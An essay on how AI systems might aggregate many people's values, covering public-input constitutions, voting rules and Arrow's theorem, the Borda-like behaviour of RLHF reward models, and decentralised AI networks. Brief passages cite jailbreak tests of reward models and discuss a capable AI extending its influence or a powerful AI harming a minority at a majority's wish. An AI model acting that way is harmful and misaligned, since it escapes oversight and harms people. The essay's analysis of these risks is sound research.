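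AI systems would be easier to question, but anyone with enough hardware can copy them. If a hundred people vote 60 to 40, and an AI system with standing agrees with the minority, 21 copies of it reverse the result. Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude AI systems just because they would outvote everyone else, and compares this to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The comparison is weaker when somebody makes copies to win a vote, since those voters were created for their opinion. Counting identical copies as one voter would deal with the simplest cases, but the owner could make each copy slightly different, so the designers would have to specify how much two systems must differ to count as separate voters. Kaplan's network, in which people's AI agents share in the vote, would need such a rule from the start.

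### Different measurements of the same person

Once a system has a list of members, it still needs a way to find out what they value. It could use votes, purchases, surveys, observed behaviour or brain scans. Baum says that if each person had one consistent set of values, these methods would give much the same answers and the choice between them would be mostly practical.

His evidence that they don't is a review of 41 studies of time preference, which is how much people value gains and losses now compared with later ones. Economists express this as a yearly discount rate, r. A loss of size X that will occur in t years counts today as

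X / (1 + r)^t

The discount rates in the studies ranged from −6% to infinity. For a loss of 100 in 50 years' time, a rate of −6% gives a present value of about 2,200, a rate of 3% gives 23, and an infinite rate gives zero. An AI system using the −6% rate would make large sacrifices to prevent the loss, while one using the infinite rate would ignore it. These rates are the extremes, and some of the variation comes from differences in what people were gaining or losing, such as money or health. But Baum attributes much of it to the measurement procedures themselves, so a designer's choice of procedure partly determines the discount rate.

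The same thing can happen with one person, such as Baum's fast-driving environmentalist. Recording her driving and giving her a short questionnaire are both technically easy, and designers could claim that either one reveals her "true" view. The choice could matter a good deal across a whole fleet, since one study Baum cites found that a self-driving car's energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on its programming. If the designers chose the method that gives the better result, they would have to decide for themselves whether saving time is better than saving energy. They could instead let her choose the method, but many people would probably keep the car's default setting.

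Some writers would instead measure what people would want after careful reflection, as coherent extrapolated volition is meant to do. This could remove some inconsistencies, but Baum doubts that it reliably improves values. The philosopher David Benatar reasoned carefully from the idea that bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them, and concluded that it is wrong to have children. If everyone followed his view, humanity would end. Anyone who thinks his reflection went wrong needs a standard other than reflection to judge it by. Designers must also decide whether the idealised people reflect alone or together, how long they reflect, and what to do if their values are still inconsistent afterwards.

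Most systems can question only some of the people who have standing, so the result also depends on who is sampled. Suppose that 80% of Americans and 40% of everyone else prefer answer A to answer B. If Americans make up a third of the sample, A wins with 53%. If they make up 4%, roughly their share of the world's population, A gets 42% and loses. Opinions are the same in both cases, but a model trained on the first sample would favor A even though most of the world prefers B.

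### What two companies decided before and after asking

Two AI companies have asked samples of the public how their models should behave. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to produce another from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with one another's statements. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked answers to sensitive prompts, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

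| Decision | Public constitution | Collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the United States | People living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States |
| Entry condition | Some familiarity with generative AI | Ability to read English |
| Starting material | 21 statements from the organisers | Prompts from OpenAI, with four answers to each |
| What participants could add | Statements for others to vote on | Reasons for their rankings, and scoring criteria of their own |
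| Who could leave a proposal out | The organisers, through moderation and a cut-off | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

Huang and colleagues list many of these as "subjective decision points". They used the familiarity test because their pilot studies without it had produced poor data. They assumed that it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But 42% had not, and people who have never followed news about AI may have different worries about it. The survey company also could not balance the sample by race.

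Seven of the 21 starting statements came directly from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, but 275 statements remained after moderation, so the organisers doubt that their starting statements made much difference. Moderation probably mattered more. Besides removing duplicates, nonsense and hateful statements, the moderators rejected proposals that they thought a constitution could not implement, including one that the AI should report illegal activity. That was reasonable for a chatbot with no way of contacting anyone, but a model that can send email could follow such a rule.

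The organisers then had to decide which statements to include. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers ranked each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Pr(agree with s in group 1) × Pr(agree with s in group 2)

They kept the highest-ranked statements until the new constitution had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which set the minimum score at 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed about 85% agreement in each. If one group agreed unanimously, 70% support in the other would not be enough. If that second group made up a tenth of the participants, the statement would fail despite 97% support overall.

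The length of the company's constitution thus determined how much the public's could contain. Huang and colleagues chose this limit to reduce the risk of problems in training and to make the two constitutions comparable, and they acknowledge that there was no correct number. They describe making the choice after the voting. This slightly changes what the weak relocation claim requires. An aggregation rule has to exist before a system can combine the inputs, but not before people provide them. Fixing the rule beforehand would still be better, because organisers who have the votes can see which proposals each cut-off would admit. Nothing suggests that these organisers exploited that, and other people can test different cut-offs on the published data.

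Participants still influenced the outcome. The model trained on their constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions than the one trained on Anthropic's, with equivalent results in language and mathematics. This suggests that the organisers' decisions had not already determined everything, though it doesn't show that a different sample would have produced the same improvement.

OpenAI's participants had less control over the material. They did not read the Model Spec or propose prompts for others to consider. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four answers per prompt, three of which OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions. As with Freedman's jury, their choices depended on which answers they saw.

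To find disagreements, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI warns that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data. The 80% therefore measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and using a different model might reveal other disagreements.

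Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Its reviewers considered dangers that no individual ranking would reveal, such as large-scale political manipulation. Since participants had judged each behaviour in isolation, this is a good reason to examine the proposals again, but a weaker reason to leave participants out of that examination. OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant, which it lists as a limitation of the study.

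OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt changes that would apply higher in its hierarchy of instructions. The rules with the most authority over the model are therefore the least likely to change in response to public input, which is a mild form of entrenchment. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as an evolving document with a process for modifying its parts, but in this exercise the public only supplied evidence for that process, and the company made the decisions.

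Participants were not asked to decide on the procedure in either exercise. Anthropic's participants could write new statements, which gave them some control over the agenda, and the website included a feedback form. But they were told to write principles about the AI's behaviour, and the moderators removed irrelevant statements, which would probably have included a proposal to include teenagers or change the cut-off.

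## How inputs are weighted and combined

The cut-off that Anthropic's organisers applied to the public's statements was part of an aggregation rule, and they could have chosen many other rules. The best-studied ones come from elections and use different parts of each person's ranking, so the same rankings can produce different winners.

### Four rules and one set of voters

Freedman tried four aggregation rules on her juries. Plurality picks the option with the most first choices, and Copeland's method picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. Instant runoff removes options and passes their votes to each voter's next remaining choice until one option has more than half the votes. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

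An option that wins all its head-to-head contests is called a Condorcet winner. A rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one, such as Copeland's, is called a Condorcet method.

Suppose that 100 people rank the options W, X, Y and Z as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | W | X | Y | Z |
| 26 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 15 | Y | Z | X | W |
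| 17 | Z | Y | X | W |

Three of the rules need only one count each:

| Option | First choices | Borda points | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 42 | 126 | 0 |
| X | 26 | 194 | 3 |
| Y | 15 | 173 | 2 |
| Z | 17 | 107 | 1 |

W wins under plurality, and X wins under both Borda and Copeland. Z wins under instant runoff, which takes three rounds. Y is eliminated first, and its 15 votes pass to Z, which then has 32. X is eliminated next, with 26 votes. Those voters' second choice, Y, is already out, so their votes also pass to Z, which beats W by 58 to 42.

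Each of these winners has a reasonable claim. W has the most enthusiastic supporters, although 58 people put it last. Z has majority support against the strongest remaining rival, although it would lose to X by 68 to 32 and to Y by 83 to 17. X would beat any other option in a straight vote, but only about a quarter of the voters like it best. Whoever runs the vote has to decide which of these facts counts, since that can't be worked out from the rankings.

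The example also gives everyone one vote, which is a decision about weights. If each of W's 42 supporters had 1.4 votes, they would have 58.8 votes against the other voters' 58, and W would win under plurality, instant runoff and Copeland. Under Borda, X would still win unless each of W's supporters had more than about 2.6 votes. The effect of a given weight therefore depends on the aggregation rule.

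### Disagreements that make the rule matter

For many sets of rankings, the choice of rule does not change the winner. Suppose 70 people rank A, B, C and 30 rank B, C, A. A wins under plurality and instant runoff because it has 70 first choices. It also wins under pairwise comparison, beating each of the other options 70 to 30, and under the Borda count, with 140 points to B's 130 and C's 30. All four rules pick A, even though 30 people rank it last.

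If the split is 60 to 40 instead, A still has a majority of first choices and wins every head-to-head contest. But A now gets 120 Borda points and B gets 140, so only Borda switches to B. If a of the 100 people rank A first, A gets 2a points and B gets 200 − a, so A needs more than two thirds of the voters to win under Borda.

In the first example, the largest group's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the rest split their first choices three ways. In the second, a modest majority has a favourite that the minority likes least, while everyone ranks B first or second. The aggregation rule matters most in cases like these, and much less when one option is broadly popular or a large majority shares a favourite.

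In the second example, C also changes the result, even though it cannot win because everyone ranks it below B. Without C, A would beat B by 60 Borda points to 40. Under Borda, whoever draws up the list of options could therefore reverse the result by adding an option that nobody prefers to B.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that problems of this kind are not peculiar to a few badly designed rules. In its usual modern form, his theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and it has four conditions:

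1. Unrestricted domain: whatever rankings people submit, the rule produces a complete and consistent group ranking. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
2. Unanimity: if everyone ranks A above B, so does the group.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other.
4. No dictator: there is no person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's preference, whatever everyone else thinks.

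If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no rule meets all four conditions.

All four voting rules violate independence. Borda does so in the example with C. In the profile of 100 voters, plurality places W above Z, but Z would win if they were the only options. Copeland's method does so when majority preferences form a cycle. If three people rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each option has one win, so Copeland's method ties A and B, but A would beat B if C withdrew.

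The theorem strengthens one part of the case against continuous value integration. No aggregation rule is fair in every respect, so designers must give up at least one attractive condition, and choosing which is an ethical decision. The aggregation rule in θ_0 is therefore unlikely to be a neutral technical detail.

This does not establish the strong relocation claim. The theorem doesn't depend on time, so it applies equally to a developer who polls the public once and fixes the result forever. A developer who writes down her own values avoids the problem, but only by becoming the dictator that the fourth condition excludes. The theorem also doesn't show that group decisions are arbitrary. It implies that every rule breaks a condition for some possible set of rankings, but not that such rankings are common or that all violations are equally serious.

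Arrow's conditions also exclude information about how strongly people feel. If designers could measure everyone's preferences on one common scale, they could add up the scores, and the group's choice between A and B would depend only on people's scores for A and B. They would then need a way to decide whether one person's 7 means as much as another's, which is again a decision about measurement.

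### A voting rule that nobody chose

Many developers of AI systems have never consciously picked a voting rule. Companies train chatbots on people's judgements using reinforcement learning from human feedback. A standard step in this method is to pool comparisons from many people and train one reward model to predict the choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula that Freedman also uses for individuals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that such a reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule.

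Let p(a,b) be the share of people who prefer option a to option b. If there are N options, the Borda count of a is proportional to its average share across these comparisons:

BC(a) = (1/N) × the sum of p(a,b) over all options b

Training gives each option a score u. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, every option a satisfies

the sum of σ(u(a) − u(b)) over the other options b = the sum of p(a,b) over the other options b

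where σ(u(a) − u(b)) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers a to b. (This leaves out a small correction that the proof includes and that does not affect the order.) The left side is the support that the model predicts for a, and the right side is the support that a actually received. An option with a higher score has more predicted support, so it must also have had more actual support, and the scores put the options in Borda order.

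In the 60–40 example, A's shares against B and C add up to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while B's add up to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so the trained model gives B the highest score. Solving the equations gives a predicted 42% chance that a random person prefers A to B, although 60% of people do. A developer who thinks of training as "learning what people prefer" may not realize that the rule overrides the majority here.

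The theorem assumes unlimited data, scores that can take any value, and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. If a company asked people only about A and B, for example, A would get the higher score, so the choice of questions also acts as a kind of weighting. The number of answers each person gives does too, because someone who supplies 50 comparisons has ten times the influence of someone who supplies five.

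Borda also has a drawback when some people have much more at stake than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges, most of them from high-income families. The majority would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention them less. If 20% of users would gain 10 units from the information and the other 80% would lose 1 unit by reading it, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons count against it. The paper also proves that no method can always recover these averages from comparisons alone, because people with mild and strong preferences give the same answers. A developer who wants to account for how strongly people feel has to collect a different kind of data. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the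 most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

People can also gain by giving false answers. In the 60–40 example, if 21 of A's 60 supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 140 to 119, and A would win with 120. Like Borda, every other non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners sometimes rewards dishonest voting. This matters for a system that runs continuously, because participants would have many chances to learn which answers work.

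The same researchers compared ways of combining conflicting judgements, using a public dataset in which people had rated half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They tested the resulting reward models on "jailbreaks", prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The researchers then trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, so that one very bad rating could count heavily. With the best of these models, the rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they used the average of the range instead, the same model's rate was 32.1%, so the improvement came from judging answers by the bottom of the range.

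### Changing the raters and changing the method

A larger experiment compared how much a model's behavior depends on whose feedback trains it and on how developers process that feedback. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, and they disagreed roughly 85% of the time.

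The researchers used these ratings to fine-tune seven language models, changing one decision at a time, and pooled the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the new answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores in 85% of cases. In the table, rater effects are differences between models trained on two groups' ratings, and the other effects are changes from the original model. An effect of 0.05 is five percentage points.

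| Decision | Versions compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness +0.049 |
| Raters | White instead of Black | Emotional awareness +0.046 |
| Raters | Female instead of male | Toxicity −0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points | Toxicity −0.242 |
| Rating scale | Three points | Toxicity −0.225 |
| Rating scale | Two points | Toxicity −0.198 |
| Disagreement | Keep all ratings | Toxicity −0.242 |
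| Disagreement | Average them | Toxicity −0.229 |
| Disagreement | Majority vote | Toxicity −0.158 |
| Disagreement | Use one rater | Toxicity −0.146 |
| Disagreement | Keep only unanimous ratings | Toxicity −0.039 |
| Optimisation method | DPO | Toxicity −0.159, emotional awareness +0.084 |
| Optimisation method | GRPO | Toxicity −0.020, emotional awareness +0.029 |

(DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, has the model write several answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average.)

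The choice of raters affected toxicity, but the technical decisions often had a larger effect. Replacing men's ratings with women's lowered toxicity by 0.035, while replacing a majority vote with the full set of ratings lowered it by 0.084. Developers may see the handling of disagreement as routine data cleaning and publish their raters' demographics but not how they handled disagreement, although on these results it could matter more.

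Some of the difference may come from the amount of data. If raters disagreed on 85% of the pairs, keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the training data, which could explain why unanimity did so badly. The paper's main text does not report equal-sized datasets for this comparison. The amount of data is a less convincing explanation for majority voting's result, since averaging also reduces each pair to one rating and performed nearly as well as keeping all the ratings.

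Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement improves safety as well as inclusion. Their results support the safety claim as far as toxicity is concerned, at least for prompts about gender. They provide less evidence about inclusion, because the experiment measured how toxic the answers were, not how well they matched what participants wanted. A method could reduce toxicity further than most raters would like. Choosing between aggregation rules by toxicity requires deciding in advance that less toxicity is better, which is sensible but still specifies a value.

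### Majorities that want to harm a minority

Thomas Cederborg argues that the danger goes beyond a poor choice of rule. He considers a very powerful AI that does what a group wants, and asks what each definition of "what the group wants" would allow the AI to do to an individual.

His simplest case is an AI that follows a Condorcet method. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would mildly prefer the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. That option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI must choose it, however weak the majority's preference is and however terrible the result would be for everyone else. An elected government rarely faces this situation because persecuting half the population would risk civil war, and people who barely care about a policy won't vote for it if it carries that risk. A sufficiently powerful AI could remove the risk.

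Plurality and instant runoff would give the same result, since a majority ranks harm first. Borda might give a different one. If the majority's second choice is to leave people alone, and the minority ranks that first and harm last, the case has the same form as the 60–40 example. A third option in the middle of the minority's ranking would then be enough to prevent the harm. But this protection would depend on which options are listed, and a majority of more than two thirds could still overcome it in a three-way vote.

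Counting intensity creates a different problem, because it could let one person impose an outcome on everybody else. One method rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance and then adds them up, so that nobody gains influence by using bigger numbers. Cederborg imagines a man, Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all the others equally worthless. If there are N options, rescaling puts Bob's favourite about √N above the rest. For someone whose preferences are spread evenly, the gap between best and worst is only about 3.5. Bob can therefore outvote m such people if N is greater than about 12m². For eight billion people, that is roughly 8 × 10^20 options. No election has nearly that many, but a very powerful AI might have that many ways to rearrange the world.

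A bargaining procedure might protect minorities better. In one version of coherent extrapolated volition, a delegate represents each person, and the delegates negotiate as if a randomly chosen vote would decide the outcome. A narrow majority can no longer count on winning, so it has to compromise. But this gives an advantage to anyone who wants to hurt others. If a fraction f of the delegates would vote for an outcome that harms everyone else by L, the expected harm to the others is fL. They should be willing to give up nearly that much to prevent the vote, so a group that wants to do more harm can get larger concessions.

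Cederborg thinks the obvious remedy, allowing only Pareto improvements, would leave nothing to choose from. A Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off than they would be without the AI. Among billions of people, at least one will probably believe that an AI that doesn't punish heretics is worse than no AI, and at least one heretic will object to being punished, so together they would veto every option.

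He concludes that a safe AI must give each person meaningful influence over the preferences it adopts about them. He also thinks that an AI designed to do what the group wants can't do this. Suppose everyone except Dave wants Dave to stop enjoying cracking his knuckles, they all care equally about it, and nobody objects on principle to changing him. An AI that carries out the group's will would change Dave, while one that leaves him in control of such preferences would not.

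Some critics expect developers to build AI that follows its operators' instructions, since this is easier and the people paying for it would rather it followed their goals than everyone's. Cederborg answers that such a system could still be a step towards building, perhaps in a hurry, one that serves a whole population. This answer seems fair, although it concerns when to study the problem, not how serious it is.

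Another reply is that fanatics and heretics would usually find a bargain. If a fanatic likes both cake and persecution, everyone may be better off if he gets extra cake and leaves the heretics alone, and people with such views already trade with one another. The critic who suggested this later accepted that one person who refuses bribes on moral grounds would block every Pareto improvement over having no AI. He then proposed comparing each option with an AI that already exists but does nothing. Cederborg responded that someone might consider an inactive AI harmless and still object to any active one that leaves heretics unpunished. The critic found this less persuasive than the earlier objection, and also thought that reflection might remove some of the worst preferences. The bargaining reply is stronger when applied to procedures that don't require unanimity, since one stubborn person can't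 block those.

A different, more far-reaching reply is that anyone who combines thousands of people's values must make value-laden choices to resolve their disagreements, and so really aligns the AI with their own idea of what is good. This is close to the strong relocation claim, and it overstates the designer's control. The person who chose majority rule for the three owners' self-driving car, for example, did not choose how it drove.

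Cederborg's cases are extreme and depend on an AI that can do almost anything, but they are still a good reason to limit what a vote can decide, for example with rights that no majority can override. But such rights fix part of the outcome in advance. They can also conflict with unanimity, one of Arrow's conditions. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that if at least two people each have the final say over some personal matter, then for some sets of preferences everyone would prefer another available option to the result.

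### How often real ballots produce different winners

If common rules nearly always picked the same winner, a designer's choice of rule would affect the result less and the inputs would affect it more. Much of the evidence from real voting suggests that they do. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, by Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, compared Condorcet, Borda and plurality in four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *The Unexpected Consensus Among Voting Methods*, the researchers found strong support for consensus among the three, contrary to two centuries of pessimistic thought experiments and simulations.

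Later work on other data reached similar conclusions. Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019), in *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, found rather high consensus among rules and few signs that majority cycles are a practical problem. Mattei (2011), in *Empirical evaluation of voting rules with strictly ordered preference data*, also found high consensus and almost no cycles. Cycles can't arise if people's preferences line up along a single scale, such as left to right, but Mattei found almost no support for restrictions of this kind. The rules can therefore agree even when preferences aren't so orderly.

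The largest study, the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, covers about 4,000 elections with ranked ballots, roughly half of them political elections in the United States, Australia and Scotland. It reports that instant runoff and Condorcet methods agreed "an overwhelming amount of the time". Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) studied 182 American elections in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* and rarely saw the known defects of instant runoff. The exception was that many ballots ran out of ranked candidates before the final round, so winners often lacked a majority of all the votes cast.

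*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) helps to explain the agreement. More than 99% of the real and simulated elections it examined had a Condorcet winner. In a three-candidate race with a Condorcet winner, instant runoff picks someone else only if that winner has the fewest first choices, because a Condorcet winner who reaches the second round wins it. X loses in the four-option example for a similar reason. It starts with 26 first choices but falls to last after Y's votes move to Z.

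Other pairs of rules agree less often. Tideman (2023), in *Choosing among the Variety of proposed Voting Reforms*, reports a finding by Chang-Geun Song that, for some pairs, the choice between two rules changes the outcome in as few as 2.54% of cases. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) mentions a comparison in which plurality and a version of Borda picked the same winner only about 76% of the time. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) found that in realistic simulations Borda often picks winners closer to the median voter than instant runoff or Condorcet methods. This matters for AI because standard training approximates Borda.

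Experts can disagree about which rule is better even when the rules usually produce the same result. IMD ranks instant runoff among the best-performing methods, but Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* places it, along with plurality, at the bottom on every measure analysed. The paper also reports a stark performance gap between Condorcet methods and the rest.

The reassuring results may not carry over to AI decisions. Parties and primaries usually reduce an election to a few serious candidates, and many voters share a party's view of them. A language model can write dozens of candidate answers to one question, including several that differ only slightly, and people may have no settled opinion about most of them. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 99.63% of 538 American elections but in only 73.62% of 22,309 online polls, which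 is some evidence that the setting matters. If many of those polls had few voters, ties could account for part of the gap. But an AI system that consults a small jury would have the same problem, and the four rules produced three different winners for Freedman's PRISM jury of ten.

An AI system may also make far more decisions than an electorate. If two rules disagreed in only 2.54% of cases, the choice of rule would still change about 25,000 of every million decisions. Most of these might be trivial, such as the tone of a reply. But if the disagreements were concentrated on contested moral questions, the average would understate how much the choice of rule matters.

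A result isn't acceptable just because different voting rules agree on it. If 51% of people want the AI to hurt the other 49%, plurality, instant runoff and Copeland's method all select that option.

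## Networks with no written aggregation rule

Voting rules require somebody to collect the inputs in one place and count them. Some advocates of distributed systems think this is unnecessary. In Rosenberg's swarm or Heylighen's Global Brain, people and AI agents would keep adjusting to one another in small ways, and the group's behaviour would result from those adjustments. If this worked without an aggregation rule, the objection would lose one of its main parts.

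### Many local settlements

The best version of the reply doesn't depend on interaction producing agreement. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would reach the same values. They treat disagreement as permanent and compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Communities keep their own norms, and courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise stop their conflicts from turning violent. People don't have to approve of these institutions. They may obey a ruling because they think the process was valid, because the state will enforce it, because it suits them, or out of habit.

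An AI system would likewise follow the norms of the setting where it is used. An assistant that helps comedians may suggest a mildly offensive joke, while one that handles technical support should not. Communities would customise their own systems, and each system would keep adjusting what it treats as appropriate in response to approval and disapproval from the people around it.

This casts doubt on Seth Baum's assumption that a process must arrive at one view before it can guide an AI system. If there are many systems, different views can guide different systems, and nobody has to weigh the comedian's norms against the support desk's.

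But the premise holds again wherever two communities meet. One of Leibo and colleagues' examples is a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The law either allows the refusal or doesn't, so one community's norms will prevail. The institutions that settle such cases have rules on who may bring a claim, who decides and by what majority. The technical proposal has fixed parts too. Communities customise their systems within "broader societal constraints", the company that supplies the base model can keep fundamental safety guardrails, and users, developers, platforms and regulators each have roles that somebody has to define.

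One reader of the post wondered how the quilt could accommodate atrocities, which he would oppose even if a community considered them essential to its culture. Leibo and colleagues partly anticipated this, writing that pluralist societies often depend on widely shared condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes, although they regard this condemnation as a human construction and not a timeless truth. Where the condemnation comes from doesn't affect the objection, because a ban on war crimes limits what local settlements can decide either way.

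### Local stewards and their critics

Tang (2025), Taiwan's first digital minister, goes further in describing how separate AI systems could coexist. The talk *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* proposes local AI stewards called *kami*, named for the Shinto spirits that each look after one river or forest. Engineers would limit each steward with resource caps, expiry dates and agreements not to expand, and any wider remit would need new democratic approval. The stewards would agree on shared rules for dealing with one another (federation) and leave each problem to the most local level that can solve it (subsidiarity), with no larger AI ruling over them.

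Tang's plan removes the central ruler but keeps a constitutional layer. A national system may step in when a city cannot solve a problem, so somebody must judge whether it can. Within communities, Tang favours "bridging" algorithms, which weight people's inputs by a different rule from majority voting. They reward ideas that appeal across groups, with a higher bonus for reaching small, coherent groups.

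In a published conversation, Plex and Tang discussed what would hold such an arrangement together. Plex, who has worked on AI safety for about a decade, argued that without some common system for punishing defectors, the AIs that spend least on people will gradually win. As an illustration, if two systems start at the same size and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8% because it spends part of its surplus on people, the first will be two and a half times as large after 50 years and 39 times as large after 200. Plex thought that requiring every system to support some number of people would only lead each to do so with as few resources as possible.

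Tang agreed that a well-governed community could lose everything to an aggressor it had no way to punish. Tang proposed developing technologies that favour defence over attack, and making unbounded AI as unacceptable as Freon became after the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. Plex replied that nobody has ever held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance, and that a capable system with some control over its own design will tend to extend its influence. Plex also worried that every local solution could look good while the overall situation got worse. Tang expected communities to resolve such problems one level up, but never at "the very top level". Plex thought this was possible but was not persuaded.

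Tang's concession shows that the network needs at least one enforceable common rule, but not that the rule must combine everybody's values. Many communities could jointly enforce a pact against expansion while each decides for itself most questions about how its people live.

A commenter on the talk raised the harder case of a community devoted to maximising suffering, whose AI keeps its members committed to that aim. May other communities invade it, send in persuaders, or cut off its supplies? If so, may it do the same to them? Tang had already told this commenter that communities could write and revise their own codes of conduct, but that makes the problem worse, because this community's code would permit the cruelty. A federation would need a rule on intervention, and the communities that the rule would have to restrain are the most likely to disagree about it.

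### What repeated averaging does

A simple model shows how a group can give its members very unequal influence without anyone deciding to. The statistician Morris DeGroot and the philosopher Keith Lehrer proposed it in the 1970s as a way for experts to reach rational agreement, according to *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019). Each agent starts with a view expressed as a number and, in every round, replaces it with a weighted average of its own and other agents' current views.

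Suppose that A, B and C are deciding what percentage of a shared fund to spend on the environment. A gives weight 0.8 to itself and 0.1 to each of the others. B and C each give 0.5 to A and 0.5 to themselves. If A_t, B_t and C_t are their views after t rounds, then

A_(t+1) = 0.8A_t + 0.1B_t + 0.1C_t

B_(t+1) = 0.5A_t + 0.5B_t

C_(t+1) = 0.5A_t + 0.5C_t

A starts at 70%, while B and C want to spend nothing.

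| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 51.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 3 | 50.5 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| In the long run | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

A majority vote would have given 0%, and a plain average 23.3%. To see where 50% comes from, look for shares a, b and c that add up to 1 and keep the total aA_t + bB_t + cC_t the same from one round to the next. Substituting the three equations and matching the terms gives

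a = 0.8a + 0.5b + 0.5c

b = 0.1a + 0.5b

c = 0.1a + 0.5c

The second equation means that b = 0.2a, and the third that c = 0.2a. Since the shares add up to 1, 1.4a = 1, so a = 5/7 and b = c = 1/7. The first equation then holds as well. The total never changes, and at the end everyone holds the same view z, so the total must equal z:

z = (5/7)A_0 + (1/7)B_0 + (1/7)C_0

With A at 70% and the others at 0%, the group settles on a z of 50%. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) calls such shares the agents' social influence. A's share, 5/7, is not one of the weights in the original equations. An agent can raise its share by giving the others less weight. If A instead gave itself only 0.5 and split the rest equally among the others, its share would fall to 1/2 and the group would settle on 35%.

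Whether the group agrees depends on who listens to whom. A set of agents is closed if each member listens to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and none listens to anyone outside. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) gives two conditions that together guarantee consensus from any starting views. There must be exactly one closed set, and its members must not pass their views round in a fixed cycle, as two agents would if each adopted the other's view every round. In the example, all three agents form the closed set, and the weight they give themselves prevents cycling. With two closed sets, each can settle on its own view, and the two may disagree forever. If there is only one closed set, agents outside it have no influence on the final result.

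Agents may also keep some attachment to their starting views, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If each agent gives 10% weight to its starting view in every round and 90% to the network's average, A ends at about 52.7% and B and C at about 43.2%, so disagreement persists. *Asymptotic analysis of the Friedkin-Johnsen model* (Pironti, 2018) shows that as these attachments shrink towards zero, the agents come close to agreement, but generally not on DeGroot's value. If A gives its starting view 0.1% weight and the others give theirs 0.5%, all three end up between 23% and 24%, less than half of the original result. This takes thousands of rounds, and the views would still be near 50% after ten, so whoever decides when to stop and act can change the outcome.

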